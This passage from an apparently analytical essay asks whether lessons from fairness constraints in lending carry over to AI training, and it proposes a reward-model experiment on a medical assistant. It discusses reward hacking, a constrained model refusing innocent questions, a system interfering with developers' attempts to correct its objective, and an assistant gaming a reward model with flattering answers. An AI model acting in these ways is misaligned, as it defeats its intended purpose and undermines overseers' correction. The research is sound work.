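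These theorems have little to do with the harm in the lending model. The defaults that hurt group A are common and predictable, and none lowers a score by more than 150 points. The closest case in fairness research is a developer who trains many models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap.

Even the labels don't transfer cleanly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect strong if optimizing the measure too far harms the goal, as happens in the lending example when group A is 5% of the population. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong only if the goal falls to its minimum. Group A's average doesn't fall that far, so the same case is weak by their definition. If group A is 40% of the population, its average rises to the peak as the penalty grows and then stays there, so the effect on the group is harmless by either definition.

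### Where the analogy breaks down

A bank under a fairness constraint meets the requirement in the cheapest way and otherwise pursues profit, rather than trying to be as fair as possible. Once the gap is closed, the pressure on that measure ends, which limits the damage. An agent that maximizes a reward has no such stopping point. The lending results therefore apply most naturally to the parts of an AI system's training that also work as limits, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, and less to the part of the objective that the system tries to increase indefinitely. A developer who imposes such a limit should expect the system to comply in whatever way lowers its reward least, perhaps by refusing innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones.

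The bank in the lending model also has few choices to make, because it sets only one threshold for each of two groups. Liu and colleagues could therefore draw the whole range of outcomes as a curve, and an analyst can find the harmful settings before anyone uses them. Nobody can draw such a curve for a language model, which can produce an astronomical number of texts, so the analyst has to guess what kinds of behaviour to look for.

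For the same reason, the harm in lending is predictable. Someone who knows how likely applicants are to repay, and how a default affects them, can calculate where a constraint starts to hurt them. This information may be hard to get, but it is clear what to measure. The designers of the boat-racing game, by contrast, would have had to imagine a boat circling forever before they could measure how often it happened.

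The most important difference is that in reinforcement learning, the system itself searches for flaws in the measure, even if nobody intends it to. A credit model does not. Applicants may game their scores, and developers may run tests until one comes out well, but others can anticipate these people's motives. When an agent finds an unintended way to increase its reward, researchers call it reward hacking or reward gaming. Karwowski and colleagues treat the rise and fall they describe as one form of it.

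The earlier work they review gives some idea of how hard reward hacking is to avoid. Pan and others built flawed rewards by hand for several environments, and most of these rewards led to hacking. Skalse and others proved that only trivial proxies can be guaranteed to avoid it, whatever the environment and the true reward. Gao and others trained language models against a learned reward and found that true performance also rose and then fell, though the effect was milder when the reward model was larger or had learned from more data. This last result is encouraging because it suggests that a better measure helps. Better measures help in lending too, but the decision-maker there, unlike an AI system in training, isn't getting better at exploiting the measure while it is being improved.

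### Using a measure that is known to be imperfect

Imperfect fairness criteria should be compared with what institutions would have done without them, so their flaws don't show that institutions were wrong to use them. If prejudiced loan officers would lend to hardly anyone in group A, even demographic parity can be an improvement, as it was for the bank that underestimated the group's chance of repaying. If a regulator waited for a perfect policy, the loan officers would keep making these decisions in the meantime.

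Developers may not be able to release AI systems with imperfect objectives and correct them as they learn, as regulators can with lending rules. In lending, the damage is limited, eventually appears in the records, and stops when the regulator changes the rule. The last point is doubtful even there, because in Coate and Loury's model, repealing the rule doesn't bring back the skills that people failed to acquire under it. The damage from a capable AI system could be unlimited, go undetected, and continue after developers try to change the objective, particularly if the system could interfere with attempts to correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method of updating the objective explicitly depends on the system not interfering.

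The record on fairness gives some support to releasing imperfect systems whose mistakes are visible and reversible. It is poor evidence about systems whose mistakes might be neither visible nor reversible, so anyone relying on it should first establish which kind of system they have.

### An experiment that could settle it

A useful test of whether the lessons transfer needs a system that can exploit errors in its reward and that the constraint can push towards decisions that harm people. More lending simulations won't provide such a test, because the simulated bank never looks for flaws in its measure.

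One example is a language model trained with a reward model under a fairness constraint. A reward model learns from people's ratings to score another model's answers, and developers then train that other model to score highly. Suppose that a medical assistant serves speakers of two dialects, groups A and B, and that the reward model gives its answers to group A lower scores on average. The developers then train the assistant under the constraint that the average scores be equal. The assistant could meet this constraint by giving group A more accurate answers. It could also meet it by giving group A longer and more flattering answers that the reward model scores too highly, or by giving group B worse answers.

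To tell these apart, the researchers would need measures not used in training. Doctors could grade a sample of answers for accuracy, and a second reward model, trained on different raters' judgments, could score them. The researchers should leave at least one of these measures unused until the end. If they use it to choose among versions of the assistant, it too becomes a target, because they are again searching for a model that passes.

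They would then vary how tight the constraint is, how long they train the assistant and how capable it is to begin with. One version should have no constraint, and another should equalize the doctors' grades directly, to test whether a measure closer to the purpose does better. The possible results point to different explanations:

| Result on the measures kept out of training | Likely explanation |
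|---|---|
| A loose constraint helps group A and a tight one harms it, even with little training | The constraint behaves like the fairness penalty in lending |
| Group A loses more as training goes on, and most with the most capable assistant | The assistant is exploiting errors in the reward model |
| Group B gets worse answers and group A gets no better ones | The constraint is levelling down |
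| Loose and tight constraints do about the same harm | The criterion was a poor choice from the start |
| Equalizing the doctors' grades does no better than equalizing the scores | The doctors' grades are no closer to the purpose, or the assistant exploits them too |

More than one of these could happen at once, which is why the experiment has to vary training and capability separately from the constraint.

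The hardest part of the test would be predicting, before training, how tight the constraint can get without harming group A. Doctors could grade a few hundred answers at each level of reward, for each group. The researchers could then base their prediction on a rough outcome curve, with accuracy in place of credit scores. Liu and colleagues' model makes this kind of forecast for a bank. If the forecast also held for the assistant, fairness research would have given alignment researchers a working method. The forecast might instead hold for a weak assistant and fail for a strong one, because the strong one had found kinds of answers that nobody had graded. The method would then be useful only up to some level of capability, and the experiment would give a first estimate of that level.
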